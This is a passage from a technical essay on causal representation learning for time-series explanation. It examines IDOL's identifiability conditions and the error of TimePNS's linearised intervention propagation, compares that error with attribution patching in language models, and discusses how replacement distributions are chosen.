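IDOL uses a normal density for the residuals, so the first sum is high when they look like independent normal draws. An inverse mechanism that returned 0 for every input would maximise this sum, since 0 is the most probable residual. The second sum prevents this, because the derivative would be 0 and its logarithm minus infinity.

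The sparsity term adds up the absolute values of the Jacobian entries. The factors $a$ and $b$ show why the other terms are not enough. Let $a_t = 0.9\,a_{t-1}$ plus noise and $b_t = 0.5\,b_{t-1}$ plus noise, where the noises are independent and normal with equal variance. The two channels, which are the sum and the difference of the factors, then follow

$$x_{t,1} = 0.7\,x_{t-1,1} + 0.2\,x_{t-1,2} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_{t,2} = 0.2\,x_{t-1,1} + 0.7\,x_{t-1,2} + \text{noise},$$

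and their noises are again independent and normal. A model that simply takes the raw channels as its factors reconstructs the data perfectly and has ideal residuals. It needs four lagged dependencies, however, where the true model needs two, and the absolute values of the lagged coefficients sum to 1.8 instead of 1.4. Only the sparsity term favours the true factors.

### What IDOL proves

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sparse model that fits the data perfectly must have found the true factors. "Perfectly" means that the model assigns the observed series exactly the distribution they really have, a property called observational equivalence. The model must also have the smallest number of dependencies with which this is possible. The conditions on the real process are:

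- Invertible mixing: the raw values at one time step determine the whole latent state at that step. If one factor is the speed of a swinging arm and the sensors record only its position, this fails.
- Smooth positive density: given the previous state, every current state is possible, and the density $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})$ has three derivatives.
- Sufficient variability: changes in the past must alter the shape of the present distribution in enough different ways. For $n$ factors with $E$ links at the same time step, there must be $2n + E$ past values at which certain vectors of derivatives of the log density are linearly independent. Three factors in a chain need $2 \cdot 3 + 2 = 8$. Linear equations with normal noise, like those for $a$ and $b$, fail this condition.
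- Sparse latent process: in its main form, this condition says that every factor can be told apart from each of its neighbours by some third factor.

The last condition involves "intimate" neighbours. Two factors are neighbours if they remain dependent when all the other factors are known. A neighbour of a factor is intimate if it is also a neighbour of all that factor's other neighbours. In a chain 1–2–3, factor 1 has only factor 2 as a neighbour, so factor 2 is intimate with it and a learned factor might blend the two. Adjacent time steps can help. If something in the previous state affects factor 1 but not factor 2, its changes show up directly only in factor 1, which separates the two.

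The theorem then identifies the factors "up to permutation and component-wise invertible transformation". Suppose the true factors are heart rate and the height of the ST segment. The first learned factor could be minus the ST height, and the second the logarithm of the heart rate. The theorem leaves open the factors' order, signs, units and any one-to-one stretching of their scales, but no learned factor mixes heart rate with ST height. The learned factors are also unlabelled. Because a factor has no fixed zero, "setting it to zero" has no fixed meaning, which matters for the choice of reference value.

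Recovering the factors does not by itself give the direction of every arrow in the graph. Lagged arrows run forward in time, because causes precede effects. For an instantaneous link between factors $i$ and $j$, Li and colleagues require the two to have different lagged parents. Suppose an earlier factor $k$ affects $i$ directly but not $j$. If the arrow runs from $i$ to $j$, then $k$ influences $j$ only through $i$, and the two become independent once $i$ and the other relevant factors are known. If it runs from $j$ to $i$, knowing $i$ makes $k$ and $j$ dependent, because both are causes of $i$. This difference lets us distinguish the two directions from the data. When the lagged parents are identical, this test is unavailable, and a counterfactual could carry the effect of an intervention in the wrong direction.

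### How well the factors come out in simulations

Li and colleagues tested IDOL on six simulated datasets with 3 to 16 factors. They measured success by the mean correlation between true and learned factors, where 1 is perfect. On the five datasets that met the sparsity condition, IDOL scored between 0.91 and 0.98. On the sixth, where every factor depended on every factor of the previous time step, it scored lower, at 0.79, as the theory predicts.

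IDOL beat G-CaRL and iCITRIS by wide margins, but this comparison is less informative than it looks. Those methods require extra information, either a grouping of the channels or known interventions, and Li and colleagues gave them random groupings and random interventions. TDRL is a fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of network as IDOL but allows no instantaneous effects. With 16 factors, its correlation score was 0.59 against IDOL's 0.97. With three factors, it was 0.94 against 0.96, although TDRL missed both instantaneous arrows in the graph. A high correlation therefore does not show that interventions will spread correctly, because they spread along the arrows.

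On the three-factor dataset, IDOL gave real arrows larger Jacobian entries (0.35 to 2.42) than absent ones (0.04 to 0.18). Reading a graph from these entries still requires choosing a cut-off. TimePNS applies no cut-off in its propagation formula, so small spurious entries also carry some of the effect.

Li and colleagues call the sparsity penalty crucial, but their simulation hardly supports this. The correlation was 0.860 with the penalty and 0.850 without it, and the standard deviations were about 0.05.

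Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara (2026) report a less favourable result for IDOL in *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity*. They simulated five factors whose noise distribution changed over time or between environments. IDOL's correlation was 0.47 in one setting and 0.53 in the other, about the same as a plain autoencoder that ignores time (0.48 and 0.47). Its F1 score for instantaneous arrows, which combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows found, was 0.23 in both settings.

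Their own method, iCReN, reached correlations of 0.94 to 0.96. It learns from an observed label, such as the season or the experimental condition, that goes with the changes in the noise. The test suited iCReN, since IDOL assumes a stationary process and does not receive the label, but it still shows how far IDOL's correlations can fall when its assumptions do not hold. IDOL was among the methods that improved most when Yamada and colleagues simplified the mixing function from three network layers to one.

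Li and colleagues treat the Jacobian entries as an intuitive picture of the graph, whereas Yamada and colleagues prove, for their own setting, that an entry is zero everywhere exactly when the arrow is absent. Yamada and colleagues also show that neither theorem covers an important class of models, those with instantaneous arrows whose noise can be written as a function of the present state plus a function of the past. In these models the derivative vectors can vary in at most $2n$ independent directions, while the condition requires $2n + E$. The inverse mechanism $r_2$ above has this form, with $z_{t,2} - 2\,z_{t,1}$ for the present and $-0.5\,z_{t-1,2}$ for the past, as do all linear models. The theorems need the past to change *how* the current factors interact, not merely to shift them.

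### Does TimePNS inherit the guarantee?

Ma and colleagues say their first training stage learns an "identifiable" causal process. The theorem justifies that term only if the data meet its conditions and training reaches its ideal outcome, and there are reasons to doubt both.

The theorem requires observational equivalence, which is an exact match between distributions, but training fits a limited number of records approximately. The theorem does not bound how wrong the factors can be when the match is only close. It also concerns the number of dependencies, whereas the loss penalises the size of derivatives, which depends on the scale the network gives each factor. Because the loss is a weighted sum, training can reduce the derivatives by making the fit somewhat worse.

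Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes as many factors as channels, while TimePNS allows the number of factors $d$ to differ from the number of channels $D$. If there are more factors than channels, no continuous mixing function can be inverted from one time step. If there are fewer, the mixing function can be invertible, provided the raw values at each step have only $d$ degrees of freedom. This is plausible for a twelve-lead ECG, where the fixed relation between leads I, II and III means there are fewer than twelve degrees of freedom, but someone still has to choose the right $d$. Yamada and colleagues note that their arguments would extend to observations with more channels than factors if a suitable representation could be learned, but they do not establish when it can.

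The diagnosis is hard to fit into the model. An infarction persists through a ten-second recording and affects many of its features. If the model included it as a latent factor, that factor would stay exactly constant, so the density of the next state would no longer be positive everywhere. If the model leaves it out, it becomes a hidden common cause of several factors at every step, so their noises are not independent.

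The learned factors may still be right, but Ma and colleagues don't show that they are. In their main experiments, they score masks and predictions. Their synthetic datasets have known salient stretches, which can be used to check the final mask but not the latent factors behind it. Li and colleagues say that their assumption of invertible mixing may fail in practice and that their method is not suited to high-dimensional series.

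Necessity scores can still be useful when the sparsity condition fails. In that case, Li and colleagues expect each true factor to be a function of only its learned version and its intimate neighbours. They compare this to a video of a car in which the model cannot separate the wheels from the body but still captures the car. A necessity score would then apply to a group of factors. If the factors are mixed more thoroughly, the score still measures how the classifier responded to a particular altered series, but it no longer isolates one hidden cause and its effects.

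### Same distribution, same graph, different counterfactual

Suppose that all these worries are settled, so that the factors, their distribution and the graph are known. The counterfactual can still be undetermined. Let a factor $z$ have one parent with the value $m$, and let the noise $\varepsilon$ be standard normal and independent of $m$. Compare the mechanisms

$$z = (1 + m)\,\varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad z = |1 + m|\,\varepsilon.$$

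For every value of $m$, both give $z$ a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $|1+m|$, so no amount of data can distinguish them, even data from an experiment that sets $m$.

Now suppose $m = 1$ and $z = 1$. Under both mechanisms, abduction gives $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Setting $m$ to $-3$ then gives $z = -1$ under the first mechanism and $z = 1$ under the second. If a classifier predicts "abnormal" whenever $z$ is positive, the original value of $m$ was necessary for the label only under the first mechanism.

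Li and colleagues generate their simulated factors with an equation of the first form, where $m$ is the combined contribution of the parents. A model that had learned the second form would fit those data just as well and could achieve a perfect correlation with the true factors, but its counterfactuals would be wrong whenever an intervention changed the sign of $1 + m$.

A further assumption removes the ambiguity: the mechanism must be strictly increasing in the noise for every value of the parents. An increasing function preserves rank. If the noise is at its 69th percentile, so is $z$ among all the values it could take with those parents, and it remains at the 69th percentile when the parents change. Write $F_m$ for the cumulative distribution function of $z$, taken to be continuous and strictly increasing, when the parent has the value $m$. The counterfactual value after setting the parent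 to $m'$ is then

$$z^{\mathrm{cf}} = F_{m'}^{-1}\big(F_m(z)\big).$$

Only the distribution appears on the right, so all increasing mechanisms that fit it give the same answer. In the example, $z = 1$ is at the 69th percentile of a normal distribution with standard deviation 2. The standard deviation is again 2 when $m' = -3$, so the counterfactual value is 1, as the second mechanism gives. The first mechanism moves $z$ to the 31st percentile, because it increases with the noise when $m = 1$ and decreases with it when $m = -3$. (A mechanism that decreases for all values of the parents causes no trouble, since reversing the ranks twice restores them.)

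IDOL's theorem leaves the order and scale of the factors undetermined, but this is harmless here too. Changing them alters how the counterfactual is written but not the decoded series, provided that the reference value represents the same real state.

TimePNS comes close to assuming monotone mechanisms without discussing it. Its propagation formula divides by the derivative of $r_i$ with respect to its own factor, so Ma and colleagues assume that this derivative is not zero. If the derivative is continuous and nonzero everywhere, it cannot change sign, so the learned mechanism is monotone in the same direction throughout. The model then gives a definite answer that preserves ranks. If the real mechanism reverses ranks, that answer is wrong, and the error does not show up in the training loss.

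Whether ranks are preserved depends on the patient or machine being modelled. The assumption also requires that a single number can summarise everything unexplained about a factor at one moment. Suppose one unmeasured influence determines a patient's pulse at rest and an unrelated one determines it during exercise. The resting pulse then gives no information about what the pulse would have been during exercise. A model with one noise term per factor can fit both distributions perfectly and will still predict a precise exercise pulse from the resting one.

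## Carrying an intervention forward by local linearisation

Even when a learned latent model determines a single counterfactual, we still have to compute it. An intervention on one factor can change every later factor, and calculating the new values means recovering factors from noise, but the inverse mechanisms only calculate noise from factors. TimePNS replaces each inverse mechanism with its tangent at the observed series, which reduces the calculation to multiplication and addition. This works well for small interventions, but interventions that remove something are usually large.

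### From fixed residuals to a linear rule

Suppose an intervention sets factor $k$ at time $\tau$ to a reference value $\tilde z$. All earlier time steps stay as they were, and so do the lower-numbered factors at time $\tau$, because effects run forward in time and, within a time step, from lower-numbered factors to higher-numbered ones. Any other factor $i$ at a time $s$ must take the value that leaves its residual unchanged. This is Equation 5 of Ma and colleagues:

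$$r_i\big(z^{\mathrm{cf}}_{s-L:s-1},\, z^{\mathrm{cf}}_s\big) = \hat\varepsilon_{s,i} = r_i\big(z_{s-L:s-1},\, z_s\big).$$

The intervened factor has no such equation at time $\tau$, because the intervention overrides its mechanism. The mechanism applies again at $\tau + 1$, so the intervention itself lasts one time step.

Write $\Delta z$ for the counterfactual value minus the observed one, and $J^{(\ell)}_{i,j}(s)$ for the derivative of $r_i$ with respect to factor $j$, $\ell$ steps before $s$, at the observed series. A first-order expansion of the left-hand side gives

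$$r_i(z^{\mathrm{cf}}) \approx r_i(z) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{j} J^{(\ell)}_{i,j}(s)\,\Delta z_{s-\ell,j} + \sum_{j \le i} J^{(0)}_{i,j}(s)\,\Delta z_{s,j}.$$

The last sum stops at $i$ because $r_i$ does not depend on higher-numbered factors at the same time step. Since $r_i(z^{\mathrm{cf}})$ has to equal $r_i(z)$, the sums must add up to zero. Solving for $\Delta z_{s,i}$ gives Equation 6:

$$\Delta z_{s,i} = -\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{j} J^{(\ell)}_{i,j}(s)\,\Delta z_{s-\ell,j} + \sum_{j<i} J^{(0)}_{i,j}(s)\,\Delta z_{s,j}}{J^{(0)}_{i,i}(s)}.$$

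Every change on the right-hand side belongs to an earlier time step or a lower-numbered factor, so we can start from $\Delta z_{\tau,k} = \tilde z - z_{\tau,k}$, work through the remaining factors at time $\tau$ in order, and then move on to $\tau + 1$.

The earlier inverse mechanism, $r_2 = z_{t,2} - 0.5\,z_{t-1,2} - 2\,z_{t,1}$, has a residual of 0.5 at the observed values $z_{t-1,2} = 1$, $z_{t,1} = 1$ and $z_{t,2} = 3$. Setting $z_{t,1}$ to 0 is a change of $-1$. The rule gives $\Delta z_{t,2} = -\big((-2)\cdot(-1)\big)/1 = -2$, so the counterfactual value of $z_{t,2}$ is 1. Putting the residual back into the forward equation gives the same answer, $0.5 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0 + 0.5 = 1$.

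### Where the rule is exact and what it saves

The two answers agree because $r_2$ is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. An affine function equals its tangent, so the expansion has no error. The answers would also agree if $r_i$ were a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum, because the outer function multiplies all the derivatives of $r_i$ by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

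When the noise is additive, $z_{s,i} = m_i(\text{parents}) + \varepsilon_{s,i}$, the inverse mechanism is $r_i = z_{s,i} - m_i(\text{parents})$. Its derivative with respect to its own factor is 1, and the others are minus the derivatives of $m_i$. Equation 6 then becomes

$$\Delta z_{s,i} = \sum_{j} \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial z_j}\,\Delta z_j,$$

where the sum runs over the parents. This is the ordinary derivative times the change in each parent, or the chain rule applied along the graph. For other mechanisms, $-J_{i,j}/J_{i,i}$ is the derivative of factor $i$ with respect to its parent $j$ with the noise held fixed. TimePNS thus gets the slopes of the forward mechanism without learning the forward mechanism.

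Linearisation saves computation because the derivatives depend only on the observed series, not on the intervention. Suppose a model describes the 1,000-step ECG with eight factors. This gives 8,000 possible interventions, each of which can affect about 4,000 later values on average, so exact propagation would require solving about 32 million equations for this one record. Linearised propagation differentiates the inverse mechanisms once for each factor and time step, 8,000 times in all, and uses the same derivatives for every intervention. Trying a different reference value takes even less computation, because the latent changes are all proportional to $\tilde z - z_{\tau,k}$.

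### When the observed slope is misleading

Let a single factor follow $z_t = 2\tanh(z_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t$, with all noise values equal to zero. The function $\tanh$ is steep near zero and flattens out towards $-1$ and $1$. The factor settles near $1.915$ if it starts above zero and near $-1.915$ if it starts below.

Suppose the observed series starts at $z_1 = 2$ and the intervention sets $z_1$ to 0.

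| Series | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2 | 1.928 | 1.917 |
| Exact counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linearised counterfactual | 0 | 1.645 | 1.871 |

The exact changes in $z_2$ and $z_3$ are $-1.928$ and $-1.917$. The linearised changes are only $-0.283$ and $-0.046$ because the curve is nearly flat at the observed values. Its slope is 0.141 at $z_1$ and 0.162 at $z_2$, so linearisation shrinks the change by a factor of six or seven at each step.

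Suppose a classifier assigns the label "abnormal" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-4(z_3-1)})$. The observed series gets 0.975. The exact counterfactual gets 0.018, a drop of 0.957, and is no longer labelled abnormal. The linearised counterfactual gets 0.970, a drop of only 0.005. Someone who saw only the linearised score would conclude that the prediction hardly depended on $z_1$.

The opposite error occurs if the observed series is at zero and the intervention sets $z_1$ to 2. The slope at zero is 2, so the linearised change doubles at every step, from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. The exact series goes to 1.928, 1.917 and 1.915 and stays below 2. This error is only partly visible in the classifier's output, because the probability of the observed label, now "normal", falls from 0.982 to 0.025 under exact propagation and to practically zero under linearised propagation. But with a real decoder, a latent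 value of 8 or 16 would produce a series far outside the training data.

Both interventions switch between the same two states, so both have an exact score of 0.957. Linearised propagation gives them scores of 0.005 and 0.982. Errors of this kind can change which factor looks more necessary, as well as rescale the scores.

The error is much smaller for a small change. Lowering $z_1$ from 2 to 1.9 changes $z_2$ by $-0.0156$, and the rule gives $-0.0141$, which is 9 percent too small in magnitude. That may be accurate enough for a sensitivity analysis. A test of necessity, however, involves removing a factor, and how far that moves the factor depends on the reference value.

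Local linearisation cannot reproduce some effects of an intervention. Setting $z_1$ to $-2$ moves the exact series to the other resting state, where it stays. In the linearised series, the change shrinks to $-0.092$ by $z_3$ and then dies out, so the series returns to its original state.

### How the error builds up

For additive noise, Taylor's theorem gives the error of a single step. If the parent changes by $\delta$, then

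$$m(z+\delta) - m(z) = m'(z)\,\delta + \tfrac12\, m''(\xi)\,\delta^2$$

for some $\xi$ between $z$ and $z + \delta$. The neglected term grows with the square of the intervention, so halving $\delta$ cuts it to roughly a quarter when $\delta$ is small. The second derivative of $2\tanh$ is never larger than 1.54 in size, so for $\delta = -2$ the error can be at most 3.08. In the first example it is 1.645.

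Over several steps, let $e_t$ be the exact change minus the linearised change, and $R_t$ the neglected term when the exact change passes from $t$ to $t+1$. Then

$$e_{t+1} = m'(z_t)\,e_t + R_t.$$

Each step multiplies the old error by the slope and adds a new error from curvature. In the first example, the error carried from $z_2$ to $z_3$ is only $0.162 \cdot (-1.645) = -0.267$, but curvature adds $-1.604$. Small slopes therefore don't guarantee an accurate result, even though they shrink old errors. Where the slopes stay above 1 in absolute value, an early error can grow exponentially.

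A general inverse mechanism adds a division by $J_{i,i}$. Let $z^3 = m + \varepsilon$, so that $r = z^3 - m$, and let the observed values be $m = 0$ and $z = 0.1$. The derivative of $r$ with respect to $z$ is $3z^2 = 0.03$. If an intervention sets $m$ to 1, the linear rule gives $\Delta z = 1/0.03 = 33.3$. The exact counterfactual solves $z^3 = 1.001$, a change of only 0.90. Ma and colleagues assume that $J_{i,i}$ is not zero, but the rule already fails well before that. The logarithm of this derivative in the training loss discourages small values without imposing a lower limit. (A small $J_{i,i}$ does no harm if the other derivatives of $r_i$ are equally small, because only the ratios count.)

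The linearisation error also depends on the type of network. Li and colleagues build each inverse mechanism in IDOL from three hidden layers of 128 units with the LeakyReLU function, which consists of two straight lines joined at a kink, so the whole network is piecewise affine. If TimePNS keeps this design, its rule is exact as long as the intervention and its consequences stay within one affine piece. Beyond the first kink, the slopes at the observed series don't determine the slopes that apply.

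A piecewise affine network can also fit a function closely and still have the wrong slope at a given point. For example, a triangular bump 0.01 high and 0.02 wide has sides with slopes of 1 and $-1$. If the observed value of a parent falls on such a bump, the bump changes the residual by at most 0.01 but the derivative by 1. With $J_{i,i} = 1$ and an intervention of size 2, it would change the linearised result by 2 and the exact result by about 0.01.

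Kinks also mean that a mechanism with a nonzero derivative may not be monotone. The derivative of a LeakyReLU network can jump from $-1$ to $1$ without passing through zero, as the derivative of $|z|$ does. Equation 5 may then have two solutions or none, but Equation 6 still returns a single number, so its output doesn't reveal the problem.

### The answer depends on the coordinates

Suppose a factor $A$ without parents drives a factor $B$ through $B = 2\tanh(A) + \varepsilon$. With $A = 2$ and an intervention to 0, the linear rule gives a change of $-0.283$ in $B$, as before. If we instead describe the same factor by $A' = \tanh(A)$, the mechanism becomes $B = 2A' + \varepsilon$, which is affine. The intervention takes $A'$ from 0.964 to 0, and the rule gives the exact change in $B$, $-1.928$.

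The data do not determine the choice between $A$ and $A'$, because IDOL's theorem does not fix the scale of a factor. For the same intervention, this choice does not affect exact propagation, but it changes the linearised result. Two training runs that fit the records equally well can therefore produce different necessity scores for the same intervention.

(Strictly speaking, $A'$ falls outside the theorem, which requires every real value of a factor to be possible, while $\tanh$ stays between $-1$ and $1$. The coordinate $\tanh(A) + 0.01A$ avoids this problem, and with it the rule gives $-1.724$.)

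No term in the training loss rewards coordinates in which the mechanisms are linear. The sparsity term penalises large slopes. The slope from $A'$ to $B$ is 2 everywhere, whereas the slope from $A$ to $B$ is at most 2, so the penalty is lower for $A$, the coordinate in which the linear rule fails.

Training a model towards better coordinates can help only to a limited extent when a factor is both cause and effect. In the chain $z_t = 2\tanh(z_{t-1})$, using the coordinate $w = \tanh(z)$ makes the influence of $w_{t-1}$ linear but makes the response of $w_t$ nonlinear. Translated back into $z$, the rule gives a change of $-0.823$ in $z_2$, which is closer than before to the exact change of $-1.928$ but less than half of it.

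### Solving in full or in smaller steps

Exact propagation solves for the factors in causal order. Each instance of Equation 5 then contains only one unknown, $z^{\mathrm{cf}}_{s,i}$, because the earlier steps have already determined everything else. When $r_i$ is strictly increasing in its own factor, bisection can find the solution. It starts with an interval that contains the solution, evaluates $r_i$ at the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the residual passes the required value. Twenty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about a million.

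For the ECG with eight factors, that makes 32 million equations with 20 evaluations each, or 640 million evaluations of small networks. The time steps have to be solved one after another, but a computer can run many interventions in parallel. This may well be practical for a single record. Repeating it for thousands of records during training would be much harder, which is presumably why Ma and colleagues wanted a rule that needs less computation.

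A compromise is to split the intervention into smaller steps and recompute the slopes after each one. As $z_1$ moves from 2 to 0, the slope is 0.141 at $z_1 = 2$ and 0.840 at $z_1 = 1$. Two steps of size 1 therefore give an estimated change in $z_2$ of $-0.141 - 0.840 = -0.981$, and more steps bring the estimate closer to the exact change.

| Method | Change in $z_2$ | Work |
|---|---|---|
| One tangent | $-0.283$ | one slope |
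| One tangent plus the second-order term | $-0.827$ | one slope, one second derivative |
| Two steps, slope at the start of each | $-0.981$ | two slopes |
| Four steps, slope at the start of each | $-1.458$ | four slopes |
| Two steps, slope in the middle of each | $-1.934$ | two slopes |
| Exact solution | $-1.928$ | root-finding |

Accuracy depends more here on where one measures the slope than on the number of steps. With two steps and the slope measured at the midpoint of each, the estimate differs from the exact change by only 0.006. The midpoints needed for $z_2$ are known in advance because the intervention determines $z_1$. For $z_3$ and later values, one would first have to estimate the midpoints with a half step, which doubles the work.

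One can also linearise the whole series, compute the counterfactual, linearise again around the result, and so on. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) identifies this procedure as Newton's method, the standard algorithm for solving nonlinear equations. If $f$ is the forward mechanism with the noise filled in, each pass computes

$$z^{\mathrm{new}}_{t+1} = f(z^{\mathrm{old}}_t) + f'(z^{\mathrm{old}}_t)\,\big(z^{\mathrm{new}}_t - z^{\mathrm{old}}_t\big),$$

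the form given in *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025). If the old series is the observed one, $f(z^{\mathrm{old}}_t)$ is simply the next observed value and the formula becomes Equation 6. TimePNS in effect performs the first pass of Newton's method and stops.

In the example that starts from $z_1 = 2$, a second pass makes $z_2$ exact and lowers $z_3$ from 1.871 to 1.401, and a third makes $z_3$ exact. The runaway example converges faster, with the second pass replacing 4, 8 and 16 by 1.928, 1.993 and 2.000, already close to the true values. With one lag, every pass makes at least one more time step exact, so in the worst case a long series could need as many passes as it has steps.

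*Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) notes that Newton's method needs one pass for linear recurrences and converges very quickly near the solution, but can be slow or unstable when it starts far away, as it is likely to when an intervention removes something. For $T$ time steps and $d$ factors, a pass computed in parallel over time needs memory proportional to $Td^2$ and work proportional to $Td^3$, which is little for eight factors. From the second pass on, however, each intervention has its own series and needs its own derivatives, so the main saving, which came from sharing derivatives between interventions, is lost.

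### What attribution patching shows about the errors

Language model researchers use the same shortcut and have examined its errors more closely. Activation patching measures the importance of an internal component, such as a single neuron, by replacing its value with its value on a different prompt and rerunning the rest of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching instead multiplies the change in a component by the gradient of the output with respect to that component. This gives estimates for all components with two forward passes and one backward pass.

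Attribution patching linearises the model being explained. TimePNS linearises only the latent process, then decodes the altered series and runs the classifier in full. If $z_3$ copies $z_1$ and the classifier is the one from the $\tanh$ example, changing $z_1$ from 2 to 0 lowers the probability by 0.964. TimePNS gives the correct drop because copying is affine. A gradient taken through the classifier as well would give a drop of only 0.141, because the probability starts close to 1, where its slope is small. TimePNS therefore avoids errors caused by a saturated classifier, but it can still be wrong when a latent mechanism saturates.

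Kramár and colleagues found two reasons why linearisation can give a low estimate for a component that matters. The first is saturation, where a language model's attention weights are on a flat part of their curve for one prompt but not for the other, much like $\tanh$ at 2. The second is cancellation between effects of opposite sign. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of $-0.95$ through later layers, so its total effect is 0.05. If linearisation overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5 percent, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Equation 6 also adds contributions with opposite signs, so cancellation can cause the same error among latent factors.

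The improved version, AtP\*, deals with saturation by computing the attention weights exactly and linearising only what comes after them. It deals with cancellation by switching off the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Of the three worst misses that the second change repaired in one test, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third had no direct effect, so such cancellation can't explain it.

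The first of these repairs would carry over to TimePNS fairly naturally. One could solve Equation 5 exactly for the factors that respond directly to the intervention and use the linear rule from there on. In the $\tanh$ example, this would give the exact change of $-1.928$ in $z_2$, but a change of only $0.162 \cdot (-1.928) = -0.313$ in $z_3$. The repair would not be enough in this example because the next step is saturated too.

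Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which requires a second backward pass. For larger changes, they divide the path into $K$ parts and apply the correction in each. Under a smoothness condition, their bound on the remaining error falls as $1/K^2$. They compare this with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the same path. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) also uses a variant of attribution patching with integrated gradients because it is more accurate than a single gradient.

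The next table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to choose the correct name from two options.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
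| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Backward passes per component | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

For Pythia-410M, the single correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to changes so large that the second-order expansion overshoots. The Gemma result is harder to explain, because integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, yet both multi-step methods stop at about 40 percent. The remaining error therefore probably doesn't come mainly from curvature that is too strong for a single step.

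They also found that the curvature of a component's own activation function gives almost no information about the error. The curvature of the whole output was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). By analogy, checking the curvature of each TimePNS inverse mechanism separately may not reveal which interventions go wrong after several steps.

To find unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the linear estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the components with a relative error above one half. It flagged 40 percent of all components, and about a third of these had such an error. In the $\tanh$ example, the ratio for the change in $z_2$ is 1.93 for the intervention from 2 to 0, well above the threshold. For the intervention from 0 to 2, the ratio is zero because the second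 derivative of $\tanh$ is zero at 0, even though the linear result of 4 is more than twice the true value. For piecewise affine inverse mechanisms, the ratio would be zero almost everywhere, and the second-order correction would change nothing.

Exact measurements avoid this problem. Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect and run activation patching on those at the top. This removes false alarms, but an intervention with a true drop of 0.957 and an estimate of 0.005 would rank too low to be patched. They therefore also patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the size of the effects they may have missed.

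Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also use a random sample to improve the other estimates. Many errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so they measure the sampled components exactly and add the median error to every unchecked estimate. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Latent factors that stay on a flat part of their curve for most of a record might show a similar shared error, since the linear rule would underestimate most large interventions on them.

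Ma and colleagues do not compare linearised with exact propagation in their main experiments. This comparison needs no new data, only exact solutions for a random sample of interventions. Without exact solutions, one can still check a linearised counterfactual by putting it back into the inverse mechanisms and seeing whether the residuals stay the same. In the first $\tanh$ example, the linearised series has $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 1.645$, which requires a noise value of 1.645 instead of the observed 0. At $z_3$ the required noise is only 0.015, although $z_3$ itself is wrong by 1.871. One therefore has to check the residuals at every time step, because a later residual can be nearly correct when an earlier error has made the series wrong.

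## What is put in place of the removed part

Even when the consequences are calculated exactly, the analyst must choose what replaces the removed part. This is a replacement distribution when the mask covers raw entries, and a reference value when the intervention is on a latent factor. Either choice can determine whether the same part of the same record looks necessary.

### Removal as an average

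Let $X_{\text{kept}}$ be the entries outside the mask $M$, and let $q$ be the replacement distribution, which may depend on them. The classifier's average output without $M$ is

$$F^{-M}_{\hat y}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim q(\cdot \mid X_{\text{kept}})}\Big[F_{\hat y}\big((1-M)\odot X + M\odot b\big)\Big].$$

The necessity score is the drop from $F_{\hat y}(X)$ to this average. If one counts labels instead of averaging probabilities, the score is the rate $P(R)$ at which the label changes. "The prediction without the ST segment" is undefined until one specifies $q$. There are many options for $q$, and Covert and colleagues distinguish 14 ways of removing a feature in the methods they compare.

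### What the usual replacements test

The simplest choice is a constant, which shows how the classifier responds when the ST segment is, say, zero throughout. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (2026), which alters series to test systems that answer questions about them, points out that filling in a series' own mean keeps its level but removes its variation, while filling in zeros removes both. (Shuffling the values changes only their order.) A constant is also a pattern that the classifier may have learned to respond to, since a flat stretch in an ECG can come from a loose electrode.

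TimePNS replaces the removed values with independent normal draws, $b_{t,d} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{t,d}, \sigma^2_{t,d})$ (Equation 2 of Ma and colleagues). This tests the response to values that are typical individually but unrelated to their neighbours or to the other channels. If the heartbeats in different records are not aligned, $\mu_{t,d}$ averages over all phases of the beat and is nearly flat, so the draws are close to noise. Even a single draw can be atypical. If a value is close to $-1$ in half the records and close to $1$ in the other half, the fitted normal distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation of about 1, so many draws fall near 0, where there are no records. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that drawing every feature independently makes unrealistic inputs more common, yet the analysts in its study rated this kind of explanation the clearest.

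Marginal replacement copies the whole removed part from a randomly chosen training record. The copied ST segment is real, but it may not fit the rest of the patient's ECG. This tests how the classifier responds when that part of the input is set to other realistic values, regardless of the rest.

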